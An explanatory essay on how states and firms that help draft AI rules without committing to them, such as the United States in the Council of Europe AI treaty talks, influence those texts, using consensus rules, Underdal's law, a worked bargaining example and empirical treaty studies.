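# How non-committing participants shape AI safety standards

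## Taking part in drafting without being bound

The United States had no vote on the committee that negotiated the Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence, but it helped decide how far the treaty applies to private business. It signed the treaty in September 2024 and has not ratified it, so the treaty does not bind it.

A *non-committing participant* is a state or firm that helps to shape a text without accepting, then or later, an obligation to follow it. Such participants are common in treaty negotiations, consultations on codes of conduct and the drafting of technical standards. They attract particular attention in AI because a small number of countries and companies build the most capable systems, and drafters want those countries and companies to take part but cannot make them sign.

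### Forms of non-commitment

An *observer* may speak and propose text but has no vote. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), the terms of reference for the treaty talks, gave each member state one vote and let five observer states (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States) send representatives without one. The EU also took part without a vote of its own, though its 27 member states could vote. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) found from interviews that the United States and the European Commission, the EU's executive, still dominated the negotiation. The EU ratified the treaty in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the United States did not. Lack of a vote is therefore a poor predictor of either influence or commitment. Internet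 companies and civil society groups were also observers in the committee, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text.

A state can also sign a treaty without ratifying it. For most modern multilateral treaties, signature marks the end of negotiation and shows that a government approves of the text, while *ratification*, a separate and later act, makes the state a party. Bradley (2011), in *Treaty Signature*, traces this gap to the late eighteenth century, when the United States and post-revolutionary France began to reserve the right to decide on ratification after their agents had signed. They did so for domestic reasons, as an American president often needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or of a majority in both houses of Congress, before concluding a treaty.

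A signatory has no legal duty to ratify a treaty. But until it makes clear that it will not join, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Bradley notes that there is almost no state practice to show what this forbids. Signing can also bring privileges. States that signed the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, may sit as observers in the assembly of its parties whether or not they ever ratify, which lets them follow the treaty's later development closely.

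Signatories are hard to classify soon after signing, because ratification often takes years and not ratifying in the first two years is weak evidence of a state's intentions. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories, with entries up to June 2026, and only the EU has ratified. The United States therefore has the same formal status as Norway, Japan and Switzerland. Declarations are sometimes better evidence of intention. Norway, for example, stated when it signed that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors.

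Firms can comment on a code and then decline to sign it. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), nearly 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, took part in developing the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. None of them had to sign it. Providers can sign at any time and opt out of individual chapters, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

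Some bodies, such as ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, publish standards that no country or company has to adopt. Participants don't sign anything that would commit them, so every delegation starts out as a non-committing participant. The term only becomes informative once it is clear who has adopted the standard or written it into law. Government declarations at summits are also non-binding, but a government that endorses one puts its reputation behind it. Meyer (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, argues that such declarations appeal to states partly because they are non-binding, since a state unsure of a rule agrees to it more readily when the consequences of breaking it are milder.

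### When another law applies anyway

Declining to sign a text does not always free a developer from the rules behind it. A developer that rejects the EU code, for example, remains subject to the AI Act, the EU statute on which the code is based. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) describes the code as guidance on duties the Act already imposes, not a source of new ones. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code* explains that a provider that doesn't sign must show that its other measures satisfy the Act. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

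A state that does not ratify the Council of Europe's treaty has no such statute to apply in its place. The same text can therefore have different consequences for two participants who both wanted it to be mild. Hoxtell reports that American companies expected no new regulation from the treaty, while European companies would face the AI Act whatever the treaty contained. In line with this, the EU declared when it ratified the treaty that it would apply it to private actors by implementing the AI Act. To judge what a participant stood to gain from softer wording, one has to know which rules it would have faced without the text.

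### Consensus and silence

Many of these bodies adopt texts by *consensus*, which means without sustained or formal objection, depending on the body's rules, and is less strict than unanimity. Legal opinions collected by UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's trade law commission, describe consensus as adoption with no formal objection and no vote. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses nearly the same test, under which a decision stands if no member present formally objects (South Centre, *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, 2026). ISO and IEC share a looser definition, reproduced in Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), which counts opposition only if it is sustained, concerns a substantial issue and comes from an important part of the interests concerned. A lone delegation can therefore block a decision at the WTO but may well fail to block an ISO or IEC standard.

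Under all of these rules, the body checks for objections rather than counting approvals, so silence works as assent. *Silence in WTO* (Marceau, Walker and Koumadoraki, 2022) found that the WTO equates a member's silence with acquiescence, and that a 1995 statement on procedure treats even absent members as having no objection. UN practice is similar, in that a delegation counts as having joined a consensus unless it expressly stands aside. The arrangement suits large bodies because nobody has to gather 166 approvals at the WTO, and a government with doubts can let a text pass without praising it. France did so at an UNCITRAL session that sent a draft convention on international bills of exchange to the General Assembly. Its delegate did not oppose the consensus but put on record that the text's shortcomings would discourage states from joining.

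The silent delegation assents to *adoption*, the collective step that closes the text. Each state decides later, on its own, whether to be bound by it. Because these steps are separate, Meyer argues, a state with no intention of joining can still shape the obligations that others take on where adoption needs everyone's agreement. His example is the 2010 conference in Kampala that added the crime of aggression to the Rome Statute. Adoption there needed, in practice, the consensus of all participating states, so those that favoured weaker amendments won concessions, although some of them probably never meant to ratify.

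Participants can also block an agreement that would not bind them. Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* describes how, in February 2025, a few WTO members stopped 66 others from adding an agreement on electronic commerce to the organisation's rules, although it would have applied only to the members that accepted it. The WTO can make such additions only by consensus, whereas the UN can adopt a treaty by vote when consensus fails. *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* recounts how Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the Arms Trade Treaty at the final negotiating conference in 2013, and the General Assembly adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to three.

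Only members can formally object, so an observer cannot block a consensus by itself. Its leverage comes from the possibility that it will stay out of the treaty, or from allies that can vote.

### How a voluntary text gains force

A voluntary text can govern conduct once someone with authority attaches consequences to it, most directly through legislation. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* states that a voluntary standard is not a technical regulation until a regulatory authority refers to it.

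In the EU, a *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Following it creates a *presumption of conformity*: the authorities must assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. Article 40 of the AI Act applies this to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show that it meets each requirement, to a regulator who can use the standard as a benchmark. The code of practice for general-purpose models has a weaker legal effect. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* confirms the code as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance, but the Act reserves the presumption for harmonised standards.

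A ministry or a large company can make a standard binding without a statute by requiring certification to it in a tender. The winning bidder is then contractually obliged to comply.

Courts use voluntary texts when the law is vague. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care may treat a recognised standard as evidence of what careful companies do. Similarly, Hoxtell points out that the European Court of Human Rights could consult the Explanatory Report to the Council of Europe's treaty when assessing the treaty's scope, although the report is not formally part of it. Non-binding decisions can even shift the emphasis of a binding treaty. In Meyer's account, the parties to the Ramsar Convention on wetlands used a series of them to shift its focus from protecting listed sites to the "wise use" of all wetlands in their territory.

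Trade law has the widest reach, because it can affect a government that had no part in the drafting. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose. If a regulation follows such a standard and serves a recognised aim such as safety, it is presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily. A government that wants a stricter rule for a product may therefore have to justify departing from a standard written partly by delegations whose own countries never adopted it. ISO's *Private standards* lists the principles WTO members have agreed for making international standards, which include transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus. The agreement covers goods, however, and it is much less certain to apply to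 AI sold as an online service.

### What would show influence

Successive drafts are the natural place to start because they show which words changed and between which dates. The Council of Europe's committee released a revised early draft in February 2023, a consolidated draft in July 2023 and the final text in March 2024. But drafts don't include the reasons for changes, and the drafting group's papers were classified.

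Recorded positions help explain why a change was made, especially when they predate it. Two months before the treaty text was final, Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reported that the United States and several allies had threatened not to sign if the treaty covered private companies. Interviews can show what happened in closed sessions, but negotiators have reasons to claim credit or shift blame, so their accounts are most credible when opposing delegations agree.

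The hardest evidence to find is a comparison text written without the participant. For the treaty, one candidate is the AI Act, which EU institutions negotiated and which does cover private firms. Another is the recorded view of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) that a binding instrument should cover private actors. Neither is a perfect match, because the Act is a statute for 27 states with a common court, and the Assembly did not have to persuade any state to ratify.

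A weak final text doesn't by itself show that non-committing participants weakened it, because those who intend to comply may want it weak too. Hoxtell found that Germany, France, Spain and several other EU members put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text. Consensus can also move a text towards what the most reluctant member will accept, even when every member intends to join. The suspected party may even have opposed the weakness. American negotiators argued that the treaty should cover national security but gave way, and the treaty exempts it, as does the AI Act.

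A claim that a participant influenced a text is strong when the participant asked for a change before it appeared, those who later accepted the text had not wanted the change, and a comparable text lacks it. Influence can also be missed, because drafters may anticipate an objection and soften a clause before anyone raises it, leaving no trace in the record. Hoxtell reports that company representatives said little in the treaty talks because they saw early on that the text would cause them few problems.

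## Why a non-committing participant can weaken or strengthen a text

Drafters who soften a clause before anyone objects usually do so for the participant that wants least and whose absence would hurt them most. Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, described this pattern in a 1980 book on fisheries management, and it became known as the "law of the least ambitious program". He argued that where an agreement needs every significant party, collective action "will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". The law helps to explain how a participant can weaken a text that it never joins. Such a participant can also strengthen a text, because a government or company that expects to stay outside may prefer strict rules for its competitors.

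### The law of the least ambitious program

*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) traces the law to three assumptions. States decide by unanimity or consensus, so a measure needs the consent of every state it would cover. They choose based on the consequences they expect, and each cares only about its own gains and losses. A state that is content without an agreement can then reject any measure stronger than it is willing to accept, and states that want more must settle for what it will accept or have no agreement. Underdal accepted that arguments, side payments and political pressure sometimes move a reluctant party, but he thought the international system usually puts the burden of proof on whoever wants new rules.

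The first assumption fits many treaty bodies. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental regimes in which unanimity or consensus was the formal decision rule in 47% of cases and the working practice in 79%. Some bodies evidently prefer to decide by consensus even when their rules allow a vote.

In 1998 Underdal added the qualification that only *pivotal* parties, those the others cannot do without, have a veto in practice. Size alone does not make a state pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force although the United States had repudiated it. In AI, the parties most likely to be pivotal are the few countries and companies that build the most capable systems. Whether rules are worth having without them can partly be calculated.

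### A worked example

Suppose that five parties are negotiating a text whose stringency can range from 0 to 10. Their ideal levels are 2, 3, 6, 8 and 9. There is no existing rule, so the status quo is 0. Each party judges a text by how far it is from the party's ideal, so each accepts anything up to twice its ideal. The party with an ideal of 2 likes a text at 4 exactly as much as no text, and rejects anything higher. The party with an ideal of 3 has a limit of 6, and the other three would accept any text on the scale.

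If all five parties must agree, the text can be no stronger than 4, and its exact strength depends on the bargaining. If the least ambitious party can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose 2, and if the most ambitious party can, it will propose 4. Without the least ambitious party, the other four can agree on a text as strong as 6.

But the stricter text covers less of the regulated activity, such as the training of the largest AI models. Suppose the lowest party accounts for 40% of that activity and protection equals coverage multiplied by stringency. A text with stringency 6 and four parties gives 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, while a diluted text with stringency 4 and all five parties gives 4. If the lowest party joins the diluted text with probability *p*, expected protection is 4(0.6 + 0.4*p*), which exceeds 3.6 only when *p* is above 75%. If the party stays out, protection is only 2.4,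 a third less than under the stricter text.

That threshold is the drafters' best case, because it assumes that they concede no more than they must. At 4 the lowest party is indifferent between the text and no text, so the drafters may have to go lower to win it over. But a text at 3.8 is worthwhile only if the party is at least 87% likely to join, and diluting the text below 3.6 does more harm than good even if the party is certain to join. That leaves a narrow range in which a concession could both attract the party and be worthwhile.

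Whether diluting the text is worthwhile depends heavily on the party's share of the activity. If that share is *s*, dilution from 6 to 4 is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds (1 − *s*) / 2*s*.

| Lowest party's share of activity | Protection at 6 without it | Protection at 4 if it joins | Chance of joining needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.2 | 4.0 | Dilution never pays |
| 40% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 75% |
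| 50% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 60% | 2.4 | 4.0 | 33% |

A concession of this size is not worth making to a party with less than a third of the activity, however likely it is to join, but it is worth making to a party with 60%, even one that will probably stay out. Drafters may therefore reasonably make this concession to a dominant AI producer whose promises they doubt, but making it to a minor producer would be a mistake.

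This assumes that the other four can adopt the stricter text by themselves. They can if the lowest party is an observer, but a voting member of a body that works by consensus can block them. Unless the four can move to another forum, they must then choose between a text at 4 and no text. Diluting the text is the better choice even if the party is certain never to join, since 2.4 is more than 0. The states that wanted a weaker crime of aggression at the Kampala conference had this kind of leverage.

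Companies also sometimes follow a rule that their government has not accepted, because their customers demand it or because they sell in a country that enforces it. Even if just a sixth of the lowest party's activity followed the strict text, four parties at 6 would provide as much protection as all five at 4, and the drafters would have no reason to dilute the text.

### How a reluctant party loses its advantage

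Underdal's law applies most strongly when states are creating a rule where none exists. Hovi and Sprinz point out that when an existing rule stays in force until members agree to change it, unanimity protects it from the members who like it least. At the EU's 1996–97 treaty conference, a group of governments led by the United Kingdom wanted to curb the powers of the European Court of Justice but could not win unanimous support, so the court kept its powers. The same happens in the worked example if the members adopt a text at 4 and can amend it only by consensus. The party with an ideal of 2 can block any move to 6, but the party with an ideal of 9 can block any move back to 2. A non-committing participant therefore has most to gain from influencing the first version, because later changes are equally hard whether they would strengthen or weaken the text.

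A reluctant party can also lose its allies. In the 1980s, EU governments had to agree unanimously on pollution limits for large power plants, and the United Kingdom wanted the weakest limits. Other governments compensated the countries that had sided with the UK, and the isolated British government eventually made concessions. In the talks on catalytic converters for small cars, the reluctant coalition was large enough to stall them until the EU moved from unanimity to majority voting. Models of committee voting show that the order of votes on rival proposals can matter too.

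Another remedy is to leave out reluctant participants. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, argued that overcoming Underdal's law means restricting key climate agreements to the countries that matter most. But countries' relative importance changes. Looking back on the Kyoto Protocol, Victor (2016), in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*, concluded that limiting commitments to a supposedly more ambitious group could not work for long, because most of the growth in emissions came from countries outside it. In the terms of the example, the outsider's share was rising, which made getting it to join more valuable.

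Victor also describes making commitments non-binding as an alternative to diluting a text or narrowing its membership. Research on European agreements about acid rain and North Sea pollution found that governments were wary of binding promises they might fail to keep, but would adopt more ambitious goals if these were not legally binding. Governments then had to explain any shortfall in regular reviews. This suggests that a voluntary text need not be weak. Without the reviews, though, governments can adopt ambitious language with little consequence. At the 2015 Paris climate talks, according to Victor, a large "ambition coalition" pressed for temperature goals that were no longer achievable, and nobody in the official process had a reason to admit it because no single country was accountable for meeting them.

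### Wanting strict rules for rivals

A participant that is sure it will never join can ignore its own compliance costs, but its competitors' costs still matter to it. A government whose companies will be exempt, or a company that will not sign a code, can support a demanding text for everyone else to make its competitors' business more expensive. Economists call this strategy *raising rivals' costs*.

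*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) provides part of the explanation with a model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs from 100%. The deeper the agreed cut, the more a country gains by keeping its own tariff high while the other complies, and this gain rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A 5% cut holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The model concerns cheating by members, but an outsider that doesn't restrain itself has a similar advantage whenever others do, and it can't be accused of breaking a promise.

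How much an outsider gains depends on whether the members can exclude it from the benefits of their agreement. Countries that cut tariffs for each other can keep them high against a country that stays out, but members of a pollution treaty can't keep the cleaner air to themselves. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives this as a reason public goods are hard to regulate, since each state is tempted to rely on the efforts of others and effective punishments are difficult to design. AI safety resembles pollution control in this way because a country benefits when foreign developers prevent a serious accident, whether or not it imposes the same precautions at home.

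In the worked example, suppose the lowest party decides never to join. Its ideal of 2 reflected what the rules would cost its own industry, so it no longer has that reason to resist a text at 6. If its companies compete with those of the other four, it may even welcome such a text. Once it stops objecting, the ceiling rises from 4 to 6, and protection among those that do join rises from 2.4 to 3.6. A participant that openly intends to stay out can weaken a text less than one that lets the others hope it will join.

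An outsider loses its incentive to favour strict rules when those rules also affect it. Tougher guidance on the AI Act, for example, could raise costs for a developer that sells its models in Europe without signing the EU code. A government may also fear that courts, customers or its own legislature will use a strict foreign text as a benchmark. Both concerns give the outsider a reason to want a weak text. There is little direct evidence of participants promoting strict AI rules to burden their rivals, and this motive would be hard to recognise because a negotiator who sincerely wanted more safety would make the same proposals.

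### Do demanding agreements attract fewer members?

The worked example assumes that a stricter text has fewer members. Political scientists describe this as a trade-off between *depth*, meaning how demanding and precise an agreement is, and *breadth*, the number of states or firms that join it. The Council of Europe's negotiators faced a version of this trade-off when they decided how to treat private companies.

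Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have behaved without it. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states mostly comply with treaties, even when nobody enforces them. They argued that this was because states tend to choose treaties that require little, much as an orchestra that has cut its rehearsals can avoid mistakes by playing easier music. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms, for example, froze the number of American land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. The plan to protect the Mediterranean is the environmental case that best illustrates Underdal's law. Its negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping and including no enforcement, and pollution then increased.

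These cases show that broad agreements can be shallow, but not that they must be. Downs and colleagues noticed that regimes with many members tend to cooperate only shallowly. They asked whether states must sometimes choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a large community, and answered, "We do not know". Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) later argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that adding members in sequence can greatly reduce this trade-off, and tested the claim on the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

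The largest of the statistical tests found less of a trade-off than Underdal's law might suggest. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, studied 211 environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country. They recorded whether each text contained features such as numerical targets, monitoring or financial help, and estimated how each feature was related to the number of states that had ratified the text by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. They used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary this widely, and controlled for each treaty's subject and the number of years it had been open.

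| Feature of the treaty | Coefficient (standard error) | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −0.356 (0.160) | −30% |
| Monitoring | 0.056 (0.154) | +6%, not significant |
| Enforcement | 0.058 (0.157) | +6%, not significant |
| Dispute settlement | 0.254 (0.125) | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | 0.583 (0.199) | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | 2.012 (0.246) | +648% |

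Precise targets were associated with fewer ratifications, but monitoring and enforcement clauses were not. Bernauer and colleagues concluded that negotiators need not always weaken a global treaty to get wide participation. The main results held when they split the countries by income, population and type of government, and when they removed the protocols, which reduced the sample to 143 treaties.

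The result for monitoring and enforcement is uncertain. The standard errors are large enough that either clause could plausibly be associated with about a fifth fewer ratifications or two-fifths more. Bernauer and colleagues also acknowledge that many of these clauses may be nominal, in which case states had little reason to fear them. Downs (1998) found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements, so states seem to accept enforcement where they have agreed to change their behaviour significantly. Neither finding shows how a reluctant state would respond to inspections that could expose its most valuable industry.

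The 30% reduction in ratification associated with numerical targets doesn't prove that vagueness is better. If every ratifying state mattered equally, a treaty with targets would still give more protection if it were more than about 43% stricter than the vague one.

Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, found that vagueness could even put states off. They scored the precision of five ozone and climate treaties and found that, between 1980 and 2018, states were less likely to ratify the vaguer ones. States were also more likely to ratify when many others had already done so. But five treaties provide only five levels of precision, and the treaties differ in many other ways. Treaties also scored higher if they included incentives for developing countries, and Bernauer and colleagues associated assistance to those countries with by far the largest increase in ratifications. Some of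 the apparent effect of precision may therefore come from money and technology.

### Does taking part lead to joining?

Drafters who make concessions to keep a government in the negotiations often hope that its involvement will make it more likely to join. Elsig and Milewicz suggest in *The Politics of Treaty Signature* that it might, because diplomats become attached to a text they helped to write and feel obliged to honour a compromise that also required concessions from their counterparts. One Brazilian negotiator of the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, was pleased that one of its articles reproduced his delegation's instructions almost word for word, although the delegation had hesitated to propose them.

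To test this, Elsig and Milewicz modelled how quickly 193 states signed and ratified 52 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. They first measured involvement by the size of a state's mission to the UN in New York. Each extra representative made signature between 0.8% and 1.9% more likely. For 13 prominent treaties, they could also count the delegates each state sent to the talks, and each extra delegate made signature between 1.5% and 5.3% more likely.

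These effects are modest. In the model with the most controls, a state with a large delegation was 1.05 times as likely to sign as one with a small delegation. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a government that already intends to sign may send more people to the talks. Elsig and Milewicz controlled for wealth and type of government, but not for how much each government wanted a particular treaty.

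They found no consistent effect on ratification, where legislatures and domestic politics matter more than diplomats. The countries that sign most readily are almost all established Western democracies, whereas the newer democracies of Eastern Europe lead in ratification. The relevant probability in the worked example is that a state will accept the obligation, but a friendly, well-staffed delegation is better evidence that it will sign. The Clinton administration signed the Rome Statute to have a say in the International Criminal Court's development, but the United States has never ratified it.

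### States that never join

Bernauer and colleagues' data count ratifications, so they cannot distinguish a state that persuaded the drafters to remove a clause and then stayed out from one that took no interest in the talks. Elsig and Milewicz record the size of delegations, but not what the delegates asked for or whether they got it. None of these studies covers companies that comment on a code and then decline to sign it.

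Counting parties also gives every state the same weight. When the lowest party leaves the worked example, four of the five parties remain but only 60% of the activity does. An AI treaty with 150 ratifications could cover little frontier development if it lacked the few countries where that development takes place, and one with five ratifications could cover most of it.

Concessions made during the talks can also distort the comparison. If drafters drop strong monitoring whenever an important state threatens to leave, the treaties that keep it will be the ones where no important state objected, and monitoring will appear to do no harm to participation. Bernauer and colleagues say that, for this reason, they probably underestimate how much precise obligations deter states, and perhaps how much monitoring and enforcement do too. They also cannot rule out that the hardest problems are never negotiated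 or that talks on them fail, in which case there is no treaty to count.

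## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe's framework convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. The organisation's Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated it between 2022 and 2024. The first draft applied to private companies as well as public authorities, but the final text lets each state choose how to deal with most companies. The United States, an observer without a vote, pressed hardest for that choice.

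Some of the treaty's flexibility dates from 2020, before the negotiations, when a preparatory committee recommended a framework convention. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that such a treaty sets broad principles and leaves states wide discretion in applying them, whereas an ordinary convention imposes more specific duties and can give rights directly to people. The committee thought that detailed rules would be premature and might obstruct innovation, and that more states would accept a looser text. It consulted the public in 2021, and Hoxtell reports broad support for a binding treaty but disagreement about whether it should regulate companies directly.

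### How the text changed

The committee's Chair proposed the first text in June 2022. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied to the design, development and use of AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It excluded only AI for national defence.

The Zero Draft also defined an "artificial intelligence subject", meaning anyone whose rights or legal interests an AI-assisted decision affects. It required states to give this person a right to human review of the decision and, where appropriate, a plain explanation of it. It also gave everyone a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system and, where appropriate, to deal with a human instead. One article banned certain practices outright, including social scoring that decides who gets essential services, and public authorities'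 use of biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions.

The Chair's second version, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), still covered private actors and kept the AI subject and human review, but it no longer had a separate article on banned practices. Its rules on essential services such as health and housing were also weaker than they looked, because they held companies only to human rights duties they already had under existing law.

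The largest changes came in July 2023, after the committee's first reading. The scope article in the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentioned neither public nor private actors. The draft also dropped the term "AI subject" and replaced the right to human review with a general duty to provide "effective procedural guarantees", but it kept the right to know about an AI system. Stoyanova concludes that this draft removed the direct regulation of private actors. However, it could still cover companies, because it applied to AI systems without specifying who uses them.

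The next version, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), shows that the committee had not settled the question by December 2023. It contained three options:

- Option A kept the neutral wording.
- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them, and required states to take "appropriate steps" on private entities.
- Option C covered everyone in principle but let states deal with private risks "progressively".

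The committee was already late by then. Its original deadline was November 2023, according to a meeting note by ICC Sweden (2022), the Swedish branch of the International Chamber of Commerce. The committee finished in March 2024 with a scope clause closest to Option B. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024.

| Subject | Zero Draft, June 2022 | Working draft, July 2023 | Final text, May 2024 |
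|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | In scope, like public authorities | No mention | Full rules for companies acting for public authorities; a looser duty on states to address risks from the rest |
| Human review | A right of the AI subject | General procedural guarantees | General procedural guarantees where AI significantly affects human rights |
| Knowing that one is dealing with AI | A right | A right, unless it is obvious | States "seek to ensure" that people receive notice |
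| Banned practices | A list in the treaty | States set up mechanisms for bans | States assess whether they need bans |
| National security | Exemption for defence only | Exceptions to the principles where existing law allows them | States need not apply the treaty |

The December draft also had articles on protecting whistleblowers and preserving health, but the final text has neither. It also omits the Zero Draft's requirement that states base their risk assessments on a model in an appendix. The Council of Europe now offers such a method, HUDERIA, as a voluntary tool.

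The final text does keep some protections for individuals. States must ensure that people affected by a system can get enough information to contest its decisions and can complain to a competent authority. Hoxtell credits civil society groups with the Article 16 requirement to assess AI's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, although the Zero Draft already contained a similar duty.

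### What the treaty requires for private companies

Article 3(1)(a) of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires a state to apply the treaty to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. Article 3(1)(b) requires the state to "address risks and impacts" from all other private actors' AI activities "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose of this Convention".

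A state can address the risks from private actors' AI activities by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI of the treaty to those actors, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

The second way requires much less of a government. The Explanatory Report, which the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, confirms that the obligation is binding but does not necessarily require new legislation, and that administrative and voluntary measures may be enough. A government could therefore argue that a voluntary code for its companies meets the obligation.

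A state can decline to apply the full rules to companies, but it must still address the risks those companies create. Hoxtell calls this arrangement "opt-in", because the full rules reach most companies only if a state chooses to apply them. Others call it "opt-out", because a state can decline. Both labels are misleading because they leave out the duty to address risks.

How much that duty demands is uncertain. Stoyanova finds it hard to draw a clear line between the two choices, and compares the clause to the European Convention on Human Rights, which already requires governments to protect people from some harms caused by private actors. She also argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weak. As one check, each party must report on how it has carried out both parts of Article 3(1), first within two years of joining and then periodically.

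### The three declarations so far

Only three signatories have declared how they will treat private actors. Norway declared when it signed in September 2024 that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, with no exceptions. Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it would take "other appropriate measures", which closely follows the treaty's wording, but did not name any.

The EU also chose the first way, but its declaration is more specific than Norway's. It covers private actors that place on the market, make available or use AI systems in the EU, and it names the AI Act as the means of implementation. The EU's promise is the easiest to check because anyone can compare the Act with the treaty. Whenever the EU amends the Act, it will also change how it carries out the treaty.

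According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the other 18 signatories have made no declaration. They can wait until they ratify to make one. They include the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, the four governments that argued for flexibility.

### What governments wanted

The best written evidence of early positions is the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a restricted document that Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, obtained and published. It dates from September 2022 and contains the views of seven member states and one observer state, Japan.

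Japan called the draft's scope "unclear and too broad". It also listed provisions it considered too ambitious, including the right to human review, the right to know about an AI system and all the banned practices. Several members also had doubts. Sweden asked whether anyone had assessed the administrative burden of the risk assessments, and Malta objected to banning the use of AI in an activity instead of the activity itself. Switzerland wanted states to have as much leeway as possible in designing their national mechanisms. Türkiye, by contrast, thought the draft was too general and wanted more detail.

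The comments also show that some governments wanted the treaty to cover companies. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* notes in its introduction to the documents that some delegations said the treaty should apply to the private sector but that the United Kingdom did not. However, it wrongly describes the Zero Draft as covering only the public sector.

The United States, Canada and most EU members do not appear in the compilation. The EU members may be absent because the European Commission wrote to them in August 2022 asking them not to engage further in the talks. The Commission wanted to make progress on the AI Act first, and did not receive a mandate to negotiate the treaty until November 2022. Serious negotiations began the following spring.

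The fullest source on what happened next is Hoxtell's set of seven interviews from July and August 2025. The interviewees were a government participant, two members of the committee's bureau, a Commission representative, an AI expert, and one person each from civil society and business.

By their account, the United States could accept binding rules on public uses of AI from the beginning, but not on private ones. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. It could agree to cover companies working for public agencies because Congress had already given it that authority. American negotiators told the committee that they could sign only if states were free to choose whether to apply the treaty to other companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported them.

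The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default but let states exempt themselves. It argued that companies' AI could also threaten human rights, and it wanted the treaty to match the AI Act. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes the same division, with Canada, Japan and the United States opposing the Commission.

But the Commission also wanted wide participation, and so did many EU governments, including the larger states and the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland and Romania. They knew that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the treaty, so a weaker treaty would take little protection away from their citizens. The Commission gave up default coverage but secured the duty to declare. The United States could then sign without openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

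The people with the most to lose from this compromise live in countries outside the EU that have no equivalent of the AI Act. They would have gained from default coverage only if their governments had still joined the convention, which is doubtful for the United Kingdom. Companies seem to have been content. Hoxtell notes that their attendance at plenary meetings dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft.

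### The national security exemption

The United States wanted the convention to cover national security more broadly. Its negotiators hoped to stop governments that abuse human rights from joining while exempting their own surveillance from the treaty's rules. They also thought that democracies should not use national security to excuse themselves from the treaty if it was to become a global standard.

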